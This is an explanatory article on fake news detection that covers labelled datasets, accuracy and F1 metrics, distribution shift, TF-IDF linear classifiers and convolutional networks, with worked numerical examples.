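# Fake news detection with word-count classifiers, convolutional networks and large language models: accuracy, robustness and generalisation

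## The task, the datasets and the scores

Fake news detection is the task of deciding by computer whether a news article, a social media post or a short claim is false. Researchers nearly always treat it as text classification. A program takes a text, x, and returns a label, y, which is either fake or real. It usually learns how to do this from examples that people have labelled. Three families of program dominate the field. Classical classifiers use word counts or hand-built features of the text, convolutional neural networks slide small learned filters along it, and pretrained language models are either trained further on the labelled examples or prompted with a question about the text.

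Published scores for fake news detectors reach 99%, but the same detector may do little better than chance when the topic, outlet or language changes. Much of the explanation lies in what the labels record and what the scores measure, not in the choice of model.

### Truth, reputation and style

The program does not have to check facts, because training rewards any feature of the text that correlates with the label. The label may correlate with whether the claims are true, which a reader usually cannot establish from the text alone because the evidence lies elsewhere. It may also correlate with the outlet's reputation, and articles carry traces of their outlet, such as by-lines, house style and favourite subjects. Or it may correlate with a style that often accompanies deception, such as alarmist language and heavy use of capital letters, though many accurate tabloid stories are written that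 way too.

Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018), in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, tested which of these a trained classifier had picked up. They trained a support vector machine on weighted word counts from roughly 20,000 articles from eight sources. Each article was given the class of its source: propaganda, satire, hoax or trusted. They then ran the classifier on articles that people had rated individually. On 1,380 articles about the 2016 US election, rated by people for BuzzFeed, it most often output "hoax" for both mostly true and mostly false articles. It did noticeably better on 145 articles tied to claims that the rumour-checking site Snopes had rated, where its "propaganda" and "hoax" outputs corresponded to the false stories.

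The two tests differ in subject matter, since the Snopes articles covered many topics and the BuzzFeed articles all covered one election. A classifier that has learned which topics and vocabulary disreputable outlets favour will appear to tell truth from falsehood only when the articles cover different topics. Just 64 of the BuzzFeed articles were mostly false, so the evidence is suggestive, and it concerns one classifier rather than the whole field.

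### Labels for claims, articles and outlets

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) sorts datasets by what the annotators examined. Claim-level labels come from checking a single statement. Article-level labels come from judging a whole document, which may well mix true and false statements. Publisher-level labels come from rating an outlet on its record, and every article from that outlet then gets the same rating without being checked individually.

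Publisher-level labels take little work to collect, since there are far fewer outlets than articles, but they are noisy because disreputable outlets run accurate stories and reputable ones make mistakes. Verhoeven and colleagues still defend them for measuring how well detectors cope with new material. They acknowledge that their argument assumes that a change that hurts a detector under publisher labels would also hurt it under article labels.

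Five collections recur throughout the literature, and they sit at different points on this scale.

LIAR is the standard claim-level dataset. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, collected 12,836 short statements from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, with an average length of 17.9 tokens (words or punctuation marks). PolitiFact's editors graded each statement on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true". Always guessing the most common grade gave an accuracy of 0.208, and Wang's best text-only model, a convolutional network, reached only 0.270. Some of this difficulty may be unavoidable. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, estimate that more than a quarter of LIAR's statements may be too vague or incomplete for anyone to assess, even with a web search.

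ISOT contains 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from a range of websites. *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, 2026) classes its labels as article-level. However, the ISOT research lab at the University of Victoria says the articles come from legitimate news sites and from sites that PolitiFact had flagged as unreliable, so in effect the labels follow the publisher. The dataset also contains hidden cues that make it unusually easy to classify.

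*FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) contains 432 fake and 624 real political stories gathered through PolitiFact, and 5,323 fake and 16,817 real celebrity stories in a part named GossipCop, after a site that rated entertainment gossip from 0 to 10. The fake stories in the GossipCop part are those that scored below 5. Because the site seldom gave higher scores, the team counted every article from one entertainment outlet, E! Online, as real, relying on the outlet's reputation rather than on ratings of individual stories.

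GossipCop's headlines stated the correction ("Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing..."), so the team found the fake stories by removing the negative words and searching the web for the original. Later copies of the dataset are smaller. *Knowledge Enhanced Multi-modal Fake News Detection* (2021) counts fewer items than the original release because many, especially fakes, had disappeared and others had lost tweets that the study needed. Kishi and colleagues had 18,018 articles, compared with 23,196 in the original count.

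WELFake merges four older collections (Kaggle, McIntire, Reuters and BuzzFeed Political). The dataset record, *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data*, lists 72,134 articles, 35,028 real and 37,106 fake, and explains the merger as a way to keep classifiers from overfitting to one source. A doubt about the labels is discussed with the single-dataset comparisons below.

NELA-GT is the large series of datasets with publisher-level labels. The first release, *NELA-GT-2018* (2019), has 713,000 articles from 194 sources, with source ratings from eight assessment sites. *NELA-GT-2022* (Gruppi, Horne and Adali, 2022) has 1,778,361 articles from 361 outlets and takes its ratings from one volunteer-run site, Media Bias/Fact Check. When Verhoeven and colleagues combined six years of the series, they found that about 22% of the articles were duplicates, and after further filtering they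 kept 4.2 million.

### What the scores measure

With "fake" as the positive class, a detector's predictions fall into four groups: fake articles it flags (true positives, TP), fake articles it misses (false negatives, FN), real articles it flags (false positives, FP) and real articles it does not flag (true negatives, TN). The usual scores are ratios of the group sizes.

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all articles.
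- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged articles that really are fake.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of fakes that the detector flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of real articles that it leaves alone.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low.

F1 ignores true negatives, so its value depends on which class counts as positive. Macro-F1 avoids this by computing F1 for each class and averaging the two equally. The two F1 scores can differ widely. When Verhoeven and colleagues split their data at random, their fine-tuned language model had an F1 of 0.86 on articles from reliable outlets and 0.57 on those from unreliable ones.

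Most classifiers give each article a number and label it fake if that number is above a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake article gets a higher number than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

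Suppose a platform receives 10,000 articles, of which 200 are fake, and runs a detector with 95% recall and 95% specificity. The detector flags 190 of the fake articles and 490 of the 9,800 real ones, so its precision is 190/680, or 28%. The table compares this result with a balanced test of the same detector.

| Score | 200 fakes in 10,000 | 5,000 fakes in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 190 | 4,750 |
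| Real articles flagged | 490 | 250 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 28% | 95% |
| F1 on the fake class | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Accuracy does not change between the streams, and a program that called everything real would beat this detector on the left-hand stream with 98%. ROC-AUC would not change either, because it compares fakes with real articles regardless of how many there are of each. The coefficient in the last row uses all four counts and equals 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect verdicts. Verhoeven and colleagues prefer it to F1 because it is more robust to class proportions. That is a fair comparison, but the coefficient also falls a long way here. Raising precision to one half at the same recall would require a specificity of about 98.1%, and getting nine correct flags in ten would require about 99.8%.

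The figure of 200 fakes in 10,000 articles is an illustration, but it is much more realistic than a balanced test. Torabi Asr and Taboada used 1,380 individually rated election articles, of which 64 (4.6%) were mostly false. The articles came from nine Facebook pages, six of them openly partisan. If 4.6% of articles were fake, the same detector would have a precision of about 48%. In ISOT and WELFake, by contrast, slightly more than half of the articles are fake.

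All these scores treat the label as the truth, so a model can be marked wrong even when its reasoning is valid. Thibault and colleagues had two experts read the reasoning that GPT-4, a large language model with access to web search, gave for its verdicts. On LIAR-New, a newer set of PolitiFact statements, they examined 100 verdicts that disagreed with the label and judged the reasoning valid in 55. One such statement was labelled "false" because it had appeared with a fake video, which the text did not mention. The two experts agreed only 60% of the time before they settled their differences, so the figure of 55 is uncertain. Still, a gap of two or three points between detectors on such data means very little.

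### Three ways to run the test

A detector's score also depends on where the test articles come from. *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection* (Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve detectors under the main evaluation protocols on ten English datasets, and its set-up can be used to define each protocol.

In an in-domain test, training and test items come from the same dataset. Unless a dataset came with its own split, the team used 60% of the items for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. A random split puts the same outlets, months and topics in the training and test sets, so a detector can benefit from patterns peculiar to that dataset. A cross-dataset test trains a detector on one dataset and tests it on another, which gives ninety train-test pairs for ten datasets. Leave-one-dataset-out pools nine datasets for training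 and tests on the tenth, which is roughly like using a general-purpose detector on an unfamiliar kind of material.

Leave-one-dataset-out gives the detector a large training pool, but the pool is less varied than it looks, so the test may be less favourable to the detector than it seems. ISOT supplies 44,271 of the roughly 71,500 items used by Dell'Oglio and colleagues, who deliberately did not shrink the big datasets because a real operator would use all the available data. Whenever another dataset is held out, ISOT makes up more than three-fifths of the training pool.

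Cross-dataset tests also cannot show why a detector failed. Two datasets usually differ in topic, genre, outlets, period and labelling rules at once, and Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these factors. Verhoeven and colleagues instead use one corpus with one labelling scheme and hold out one thing at a time: other years, one event (the COVID-19 pandemic), certain topics, the less prolific publishers, one side of politics, or one type of unreliable outlet. This isolates causes much better, though all the labels are assigned at the publisher level.

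### Three kinds of shift

Behind all of these tests is the idea of distribution shift. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers to new conditions, defines it as any change in the joint distribution p(x, y), meaning the probability of meeting a given text together with a given label. That joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of texts, p(y) is the share of fakes, p(y | x) is the probability that a given text counts as fake, and p(x | y) is the distribution of texts among fakes or among real articles. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the standard kinds of shift as a change in one factor while the factor it is multiplied by stays the same.

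In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, when a pandemic begins, the news fills with words that no training article contained, but the standard for calling a story false stays the same. A classifier that gave the right probability for every possible text would be unaffected, but *Shift Happens* points out that any other classifier can do worse, because it has only fitted the region where its training texts lay.

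Label shift is a change in p(y) with p(x | y) fixed, and the 28% example above is a pure case. If the new share of fakes is known, we can correct for the shift by multiplying the detector's odds by the ratio of the new odds of a fake to the old. For example, if a detector trained on balanced data gives an article a 95% chance of being fake, the odds are 19 to 1. Where 2% of articles are fake, the odds become 19 × (0.02 / 0.98), or about 0.39, which is a probability of 28%.

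In real data, p(y) rarely changes on its own. By Kishi and colleagues' counts, fakes make up 22% of the usable articles in the 2019 edition of NELA-GT and 52% in the 2020 edition. Their detector, trained on the 2019 articles, scored an F1 of 0.787 on that year's test items and 0.613 on the next year's. But the number of outlets in the collection also rose from 261 to 519, so the texts had changed too, and the drop cannot be attributed to p(y) alone.

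Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), meaning that the same text should now get a different label. Satire is the clearest example. Two of the ten datasets in Dell'Oglio and colleagues' comparison label satirical articles as real, while Verhoeven and colleagues class satirical outlets as unreliable. LIAR gives the label "pants on fire" to a statement about abolishing food stamps that began as a story on a self-described parody site. A detector that had learned one of these conventions perfectly would mislabel satire under another.

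The correct label for a claim can also change over time. "The minister has resigned" may be false on Monday and true on Friday. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common a class is, ranks this kind of change, called concept shift, as the hardest kind of dataset shift for any system that learns from examples, because the training data doesn't reflect it. A detector can't learn of Friday's resignation by reweighting Monday's articles; it needs newer labels or access to outside evidence.

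## Linear classifiers on word counts and style features

A classical classifier counts how often each word appears in an article, multiplies each count by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and outputs "fake" if the total passes a threshold. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) date one version of this method, naive Bayes, to 1961, when it was used to label documents by subject.

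### From an article to a row of numbers

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, describes a typical pipeline, built to audit the ISOT dataset. The code joins each article's title to its body, converts the text to lower case, deletes web and e-mail addresses, and replaces every character other than a letter or an apostrophe with a space. It then lists single words (unigrams) and pairs of neighbouring words (bigrams). It drops stop words (very common words such as "the") and any term that occurs in fewer than five training articles or in more than 90% of them. It keeps the 50,000 most frequent of the remaining terms.

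Each article is now a row of 50,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. The average training article in Verma's experiment had 190 non-zero entries. Storing only those entries takes about 62 MB for 27,177 articles, whereas storing the zeros too would take about 10.9 GB.

Raw counts make poor features because common words swamp informative ones. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) corrects for this:

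tfidf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × idf(t)

idf(t) = ln((1 + N) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times term t occurs in document d, N is the number of training documents, and df(t) is the number of them that contain t. According to the documentation for *TfidfTransformer* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the 1s inside the logarithm act like one extra document containing every term, which prevents division by zero, and the 1 added at the end keeps a term that occurs in every document from getting a weight of zero.

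Verma's code also replaces tf with 1 + ln(tf), so that the tenth use of a word adds much less than the first. It then divides each row by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which puts long and short articles on the same scale. The document counts must come from the training articles alone, because including the test articles would leak information about them into the features.

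Suppose that 9 of 1,000 training articles contain the word "miracle" and 499 contain "said". The idf of "miracle" is ln(1001/10) + 1 = 5.6, and that of "said" is ln(1001/500) + 1 = 1.7. A new article uses "miracle" once and "said" three times. For simplicity, the vocabulary contains only these two words. The weights in the table are invented, and positive weights push the prediction towards "fake".

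| Step | "miracle" | "said" |
|---|---|---|
| Count in the article | 1 | 3 |
| 1 + ln(count) | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| Times idf | 5.61 | 3.56 |
| Divided by the row's length, 6.64 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Invented weight | +3.0 | −2.0 |
| Contribution to the total | +2.53 | −1.07 |

With an invented starting value (the bias) of −0.5, the total is 2.53 − 1.07 − 0.5 = 0.96. Logistic regression turns a total z into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which here gives 72% for "fake". If the article had not contained "miracle", the entry for "said" would have been 1, the total −2.5 and the probability 8%. A single word rarely matters this much in a real article, where the total is a sum over a couple of hundred terms. But "miracle" still raises the total for an article debunking a miracle cure just as it does for one selling it.

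### Three ways to set the weights

Logistic regression, naive Bayes and the linear support vector machine all output a weighted sum of this kind, but they set the weights differently.

Logistic regression models the probability directly. With x for the row of TF-IDF values, w for the weights and b for the bias,

P(fake | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Training looks for the w and b that minimise

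½‖w‖² + C Σ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)))

where yᵢ is +1 for a fake training article and −1 for a real one. A fake article with a total of +2 adds 0.13 to the sum, and a fake article with a total of −2 adds 2.13, so confident mistakes are expensive. The term ½‖w‖² penalises large weights, which discourages the classifier from relying heavily on a word that it met in only a handful of articles. C sets the balance between the two.

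Naive Bayes works the other way round and estimates how often each class uses each word. For class c it computes

score(c) = ln P(c) + Σ tf(t, d) × ln P(t | c)

P(t | c) = (count of t in class c + 1) / (all words in class c + size of the vocabulary)

and picks the class with the higher score. Adding 1 to each count matters because a word that never occurred in one class would otherwise have a probability of zero, and that zero would cancel all the other evidence. Jurafsky and Martin work through a tiny example with film reviews: three negative ones (14 words), two positive ones (9 words) and a vocabulary of 20. For the new review "predictable with no fun", the method ignores "with", which is missing from the training texts. The remaining words give 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for negative and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for positive, or roughly a 65% chance of negative.

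Naive Bayes is also a linear classifier, because subtracting one class's score from the other's leaves one fixed weight per word, ln(P(t | fake) / P(t | real)). It is called "naive" because it treats words as independent once the class is known. Bigrams badly violate this assumption because the model counts a phrase like "featured image" as three separate pieces of evidence ("featured", "image" and the pair) instead of one.

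A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest empty band between the two classes. Stanford NLP's *Support vector machines*, a textbook chapter, gives the basic form:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example

The band is 2/‖w‖ wide, so smaller weights give a wider band. In the chapter's example, the closest points of opposite classes are (1, 1) and (2, 3). The solution, w = (2/5, 4/5) and b = −11/5, gives totals of exactly −1 and +1 at those points and a band √5 wide, which is the distance between them. These two points, the support vectors, alone determine the boundary, so moving a distant point further away doesn't shift it.

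Real articles can seldom be separated so cleanly. Verma's version therefore allows violations and adds a penalty of C × max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))² for each. An article well on the correct side adds no penalty, whereas in logistic regression every article has at least a small effect on the weights. The total from a support vector machine is a distance, but a further fitting step can convert it into a probability.

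### Features built by hand

A researcher can measure the style of a text instead of counting every word. Researchers hope that people who invent stories write differently from people who report real events, whatever the subject. Earlier studies had found such differences in fake hotel reviews and in prisoners' lies.

Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Detection of Fake News*, used four kinds of style feature alongside TF-IDF:

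- Psychological word lists. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a program whose dictionaries group words into categories such as positive emotion, perception and social life. Its output is the share of an article's words in each category.
- Punctuation. The team counted eleven types, including commas, question marks and exclamation marks.
- Readability. This set has 26 numbers, among them counts of long words and syllables, and standard formulas. One is Flesch Reading Ease, which equals 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).
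- Syntax. A parser breaks each sentence into a grammatical tree, and each rule in the tree becomes a feature with its own TF-IDF value, as if it were a word.

The team also produced its own fake news. It took 240 short excerpts from mainstream, mostly American news sites, 40 for each of six subjects, and fact-checked them by hand. Then 240 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each wrote a false version of one excerpt. The team asked them to keep the topic, length and names, imitate a journalist's style and avoid anything unrealistic. One worker changed the launch price of the Nintendo Switch games console from $299 to a promotional $99. A second dataset pairs 100 false celebrity stories from the web with 100 true ones, which the team checked with the help of sites such as GossipCop.

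The table lists the accuracy of a linear support vector machine in five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Features | Crowd-written news (480 articles) | Celebrity news (200 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs (TF-IDF) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Punctuation | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| LIWC, including punctuation | 0.70 | 0.67 |
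| Readability | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Syntax | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| All features | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The 0.78 is the preprint's main result; Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) give 76% as the best accuracy in the published version. Readability features do very well on the crowdsourced set but no better than chance on the celebrity articles. One likely reason is that journalists wrote all the real excerpts in the crowdsourced set and crowd workers wrote all the fakes, so a classifier could score well by telling professionals from amateurs. The team thought the workers had imitated the reporting style successfully, but the fake Nintendo article has "it's" for "its" and "immerse" for "immersive".

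Two untrained readers also judged every article on their own impression. On the crowd-written news they scored 0.71 and 0.70, against 0.74 for the classifier with all features. On celebrity news they scored 0.80 and 0.77, against 0.73 for the classifier. Sampling error is about four points either way on 480 articles and six on 200, and the readers agreed on only 70% and 73% of the articles. The classifier and the readers therefore seem to have performed about equally well.

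The team then tested the features on unfamiliar subjects, training on five of the six and testing on the remaining one.

| Held-out subject | Readability | LIWC | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Technology | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Education | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Entertainment | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Business | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Sports | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

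Each row covers only 80 articles, so a difference of five points means little, but the gap between 0.91 and 0.51 is far too large to be chance. Almost all the errors on business and sports were in one direction. On business news, the F1 score was 0.67 for the fake class, the score a program would get by calling everything fake, and 0.14 for the real class. Real business reports may resemble fakes on the other subjects in sentence length and syllables.

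With all features together, the held-out scores average 0.80, compared with 0.74 from cross-validation within the full dataset. Held-out scores are normally lower. The pairing of articles may explain the difference, because each fake shares its subject and names with one real excerpt. If random folds put the real excerpt in the training set and the matching fake in the test set, the shared words push the classifier towards the wrong answer. Holding out a whole subject keeps each pair together.

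Scores fell far more when a classifier was trained on one dataset and tested on the other. With all features, a classifier trained on the crowd-written news scored 0.51 on celebrity news and labelled almost everything real. One trained on celebrity news scored 0.56 on the crowd-written news. LIWC features alone did slightly better, at 0.60 and 0.61.

Style also seems to be a better indicator of partisanship than of falsehood. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues summarise a study by Potthast and colleagues of 1,627 articles that BuzzFeed had rated. In that study, style features separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an accuracy of 0.75, but fake from real ones with an accuracy of only 0.55.

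Later work uses hand-built features mainly because people can understand them. *Fake News Theories* (2026) compares a small set of features, each tied to a social science theory, with TF-IDF, using the same classifier for both (XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees). TF-IDF performed better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.955, and the paper presents the lower score of the theory-based features as a trade-off for explanations that readers can follow.

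### What word counts leave out

A classifier that uses only single-word counts cannot distinguish "the company sued the senator" from "the senator sued the company". Bigrams such as "company sued" and "senator sued" can separate them, but only if those pairs are common enough in the training articles to enter the vocabulary. Counts of words and bigrams still lose information that depends on a longer stretch of text, such as who made a claim and whether the article later rejects it.

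Cleaning the text removes more information. Common stop-word lists include "not", so "the vaccine is safe" and "the vaccine is not safe" can end up as identical rows. Jurafsky and Martin describe a simple fix that marks every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that "didn't like this" yields the feature "NOT_like". They also note that dropping stop words usually doesn't improve accuracy. Verma's cleaning also deletes digits, so it would erase both $299 and $99 from the Nintendo pair, even though the price was the fact the worker had falsified.

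A linear classifier has no weight for a word that never occurred in training, and normally skips it. One trained on news from 2018 would ignore "covid". The pipeline also has no source to consult, so it cannot check the console's price.

### Cost, readable weights and small training sets

Linear classifiers remain in use partly because they need very little computation. On one laptop-class processor, Verma's code took 12 seconds to turn 27,177 articles into TF-IDF rows and 0.44 seconds to train the logistic regression. The saved pipeline takes up 2.15 MB and classifies an article in 0.66 milliseconds.

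Large language models are several orders of magnitude slower than word-count classifiers. Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, compared the two on sorting news by topic, which is an easier task than judging truth. A form of naive Bayes with 10,000 labelled examples scored 89.1% at 0.03 milliseconds per text, while a language model with 27 billion parameters and no examples scored 89.0% at about 13.6 seconds per text. The language model did better at judging whether Amazon reviews were positive, scoring 97.8% against 88.2% for naive Bayes. Sada and colleagues also tried sending the language model only the news items that naive Bayes classified with the least confidence. Sending 24% of the items gave 89.6%, better than either classifier alone in the same experiment.

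A second advantage is that people can read the weights. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025), a dataset for detecting disinformation about the life sciences, comes with a linear support vector machine on TF-IDF that reached an F1 of 0.97. Its strongest signs of scientific text included "et al" (weight 0.64) and "participants" (0.58), so the classifier is clearly recognising genre. Verma's weights for ISOT similarly link "said" and the names of weekdays to real news, and "video" and "getty images" to fake news.

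The method can also work with few labels. Verma's logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.933 on ISOT with 543 labelled articles, against 0.981 with all 27,177. However, ISOT is an unusually easy dataset, and 135 articles gave only 0.680. *Train After You Measure* (Lucca, 2026) tested small language models on e-mail sorting, using between 50 and 587 labelled messages from one person's inbox. They did not beat TF-IDF with logistic regression by the preregistered margin. But the linear baseline never predicted the two rarest categories, which had seven and eight training examples. This is a serious weakness for fake news detection, because fake news is usually the rare category. Sada and colleagues found that DistilBERT, a small pretrained encoder model, overtook naive Bayes at about 250 labels on two of their three tasks, so the advantage on small datasets is not dependable.

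Recent research still finds TF-IDF hard to beat when the competing models have no pretraining. Sikosana (2026), in *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?*, tested nine systems on two sets of COVID-19 texts after removing exact duplicates. The linear classifiers used words, word pairs and fragments of three to five characters; the fragments help with hashtags and misspellings. On CONSTRAINT, a collection of social media posts, the support vector machine had a macro-F1 of 0.957 and logistic regression 0.952. An average of five neural networks reached 0.927, and the best single network, a convolutional one, reached 0.917.

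That comparison slightly favours the linear models, because Sikosana trained them on the combined training and validation posts, about 8,560, while the networks learned their weights from 6,417 posts in two passes. On the other dataset, COVID19-FNIR, every system but one scored above 0.99. The dataset's false items come from fact-checking sites and its true ones from verified news publishers, so the sources' writing styles may be enough to separate them.

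*Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability* (2025) reports higher accuracy for two fine-tuned pretrained encoder models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, than for TF-IDF with logistic regression on both COVID-19 and GossipCop data. Sikosana deliberately excluded pretrained models to compare architectures trained only on the task's own data.

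## Convolutional networks over text

A word-count classifier treats "forged" and "fabricated" as unrelated. A convolutional neural network (CNN) instead represents similar words with similar numbers, and it processes a text in short runs of neighbouring words, so it takes local word order into account. Engineers first built CNNs for images. Most CNN-based fake news detectors copy the text version from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014), which used a single layer of filters to classify film reviews, questions and other short texts.

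### Words as vectors

A word embedding is a list of usually 50 to 300 numbers that represents one word. The network keeps a table of embeddings with one row per word in its vocabulary. The rows can start out random or come from a model trained on a much larger body of text. Kim used word2vec embeddings, which have 300 numbers per word and come from a model trained on 100 billion words of Google News. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings.

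Words that appear in similar contexts don't always have similar meanings. Among the word2vec vectors, the nearest neighbour of "bad" is "good", because the two words fit into the same sentences. When Kim let the vectors change during training on labelled film reviews, the nearest neighbours of "bad" became "terrible", "horrible", "lousy" and "stupid". Pairs like "confirmed" and "denied" probably cause the same problem in fake news detection.

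### One filter, worked by hand

A filter is a set of weights w that spans h neighbouring words. At each position i the network joins the embeddings of the h words starting there into one long row, x_{i:i+h−1}, and computes

c_i = ReLU(w · x_{i:i+h−1} + b)

where b is a bias and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. A text of n words gives n − h + 1 such responses. Max-pooling keeps only the largest, ĉ = max(c_1, c_2, …). With several filters, the pooled values form a row ĉ. The last layer is a logistic regression on this row, with weights v and bias a. It passes the total v · ĉ + a through the same formula as before, known as the sigmoid function, to get the probability of "fake". Training adjusts v, a, the filters and, if the designer allows it, the embeddings, all in small steps that reduce the prediction error.

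This example applies one filter of width 2 to the headline "Leaked memo reveals secret plot". Each word has an embedding of two numbers: leaked (0.8, 0.1), memo (0.1, 0.7), reveals (0.2, 0.0), secret (0.9, 0.2), plot (0.0, 1.0). The filter is w = (2, −1, −1, 2) with b = −1. All values are invented.

| Window | Joined embeddings | w · x + b | Response after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaked memo | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
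| memo reveals | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.0 | −1.7 | 0 |
| reveals secret | 0.2, 0.0, 0.9, 0.2 | −1.1 | 0 |
| secret plot | 0.9, 0.2, 0.0, 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Max-pooling keeps the highest value, 2.6. Multiplying it by an output weight of 1.5 and adding an output bias of −2 gives 1.9, which the sigmoid function converts to an 87% probability of "fake".

Suppose that "hidden" has the vector (0.8, 0.2) and "plan" has (0.1, 0.9). The phrase "hidden plan" then gives a response of 2.1 and a probability of 76%, even if it appeared in no training article, in which case a bigram counter would have no weight for it. Reversing "secret plot" to "plot secret" gives a response of zero.

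The headline "There was no secret plot" still contains the window "secret plot", so its probability is at least 87%. A filter of width 3 could cover "no secret plot" and give "no" a negative weight. But "no evidence of a secret plot" is six words long, and the common filters cover at most five.

### Where the parameters are

Kim's usual network has 100 filters each of widths 3, 4 and 5 over 300-dimensional embeddings. The filters of width 3 have 100 × 3 × 300 = 90,000 weights, those of width 4 have 120,000 and those of width 5 have 150,000. With one bias per filter the total is 360,300, and a sigmoid output adds 301. An embedding table for 20,000 words has 20,000 × 300 = 6 million parameters, about 94% of the network's total.

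A team that trains everything from scratch on a few thousand articles is therefore mostly trying to learn word vectors from very little text. Each article updates only the vectors of the words it contains, so a word that occurs in five articles gets few updates and its vector stays close to its random starting point. The network also has over a thousand parameters per labelled article, more than enough to memorise the training set.

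Kim compared random starting word vectors with pretrained word2vec vectors. On about 10,700 film review sentences, accuracy was 76.1% with random vectors, 81.0% with frozen word2vec vectors and 81.5% with word2vec vectors adjusted during training. Frozen vectors beat random ones on all seven of Kim's test sets, by 0.5 to 6.2 percentage points. On the smallest set, 3,775 product reviews, freezing the vectors did as well as adjusting them (84.7% against 84.3%), and it leaves only the filters and the output layer to train. Kim also used dropout, which sets a random half of the pooled responses to zero at each training step so that the network can't rely on a few of them. Dropout improved results by 2% to 4% in relative terms.

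Training from scratch can still work on short texts with a smaller embedding table. Sikosana's CNN, which scored 0.917 on COVID-19 posts, used 64 numbers per word and a vocabulary of at most 25,000 words, so it had no more than about 1.65 million parameters. Roumeliotis, Tselikas and Nasiopoulos (2025), in *Fake News Detection and Classification*, got only 58.6% accuracy from a CNN trained on 3,200 articles, which they attribute to the small number of labels.

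### What filters learn and what pooling discards

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, found that one filter often detects several unrelated families of short phrases, although filters are usually described as detecting a single family wherever it occurs. They studied networks trained to tell positive from negative reviews, and split each filter's response into the contributions of the individual words. One filter trained on business reviews responded both to phrases like "was super intriguing" and to phrases beginning "go wrong", which reviewers mostly write after "can't" or "won't".

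Filters also learn to give some phrases low scores. In a network trained on reviews of electronics, one filter gave "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5, the sum of 2.3, 3.24 and 3.96 for the three words. When "not" replaced "extremely", the middle word's contribution fell to −3.4 and the total to 2.86. A CNN can therefore handle negation within a filter's window.

Max-pooling returns a value for every filter, including those that match nothing in the text. Jacovi and colleagues estimated a threshold for each filter and set every pooled value below it to zero. This removed about 44% of the pooled values on film reviews, and accuracy rose slightly. Many of the phrases that pooling selects are therefore irrelevant to the classification, and an explanation that lists them all will mislead.

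Another weakness of filters is that even the highest-scoring real phrases scored about 30% below the maximum that the same filters could give to any string of words. Jacovi and colleagues point out that an attacker could insert a few nonsense phrases and push the filters far outside their normal range, but they left that attack for later work.

In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) trained a CNN on ISOT and used explanation methods to rank the words of each article by influence. The network had a vocabulary of 20,000 words, 128 numbers per word and 128 filters of width 5, and it averaged each filter's responses instead of taking the maximum. Blanking out about five of the most influential words was enough, on average, to flip its verdict on articles of up to 750 words. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes words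 in order and carries a running memory, needed between nine and ten. Siwek and colleagues warn against using these numbers to compare the two networks, since blanking words creates unnatural text and may distort the LSTM more. Still, a detector that changes its verdict when about five words are removed looks easy to fool by editing.

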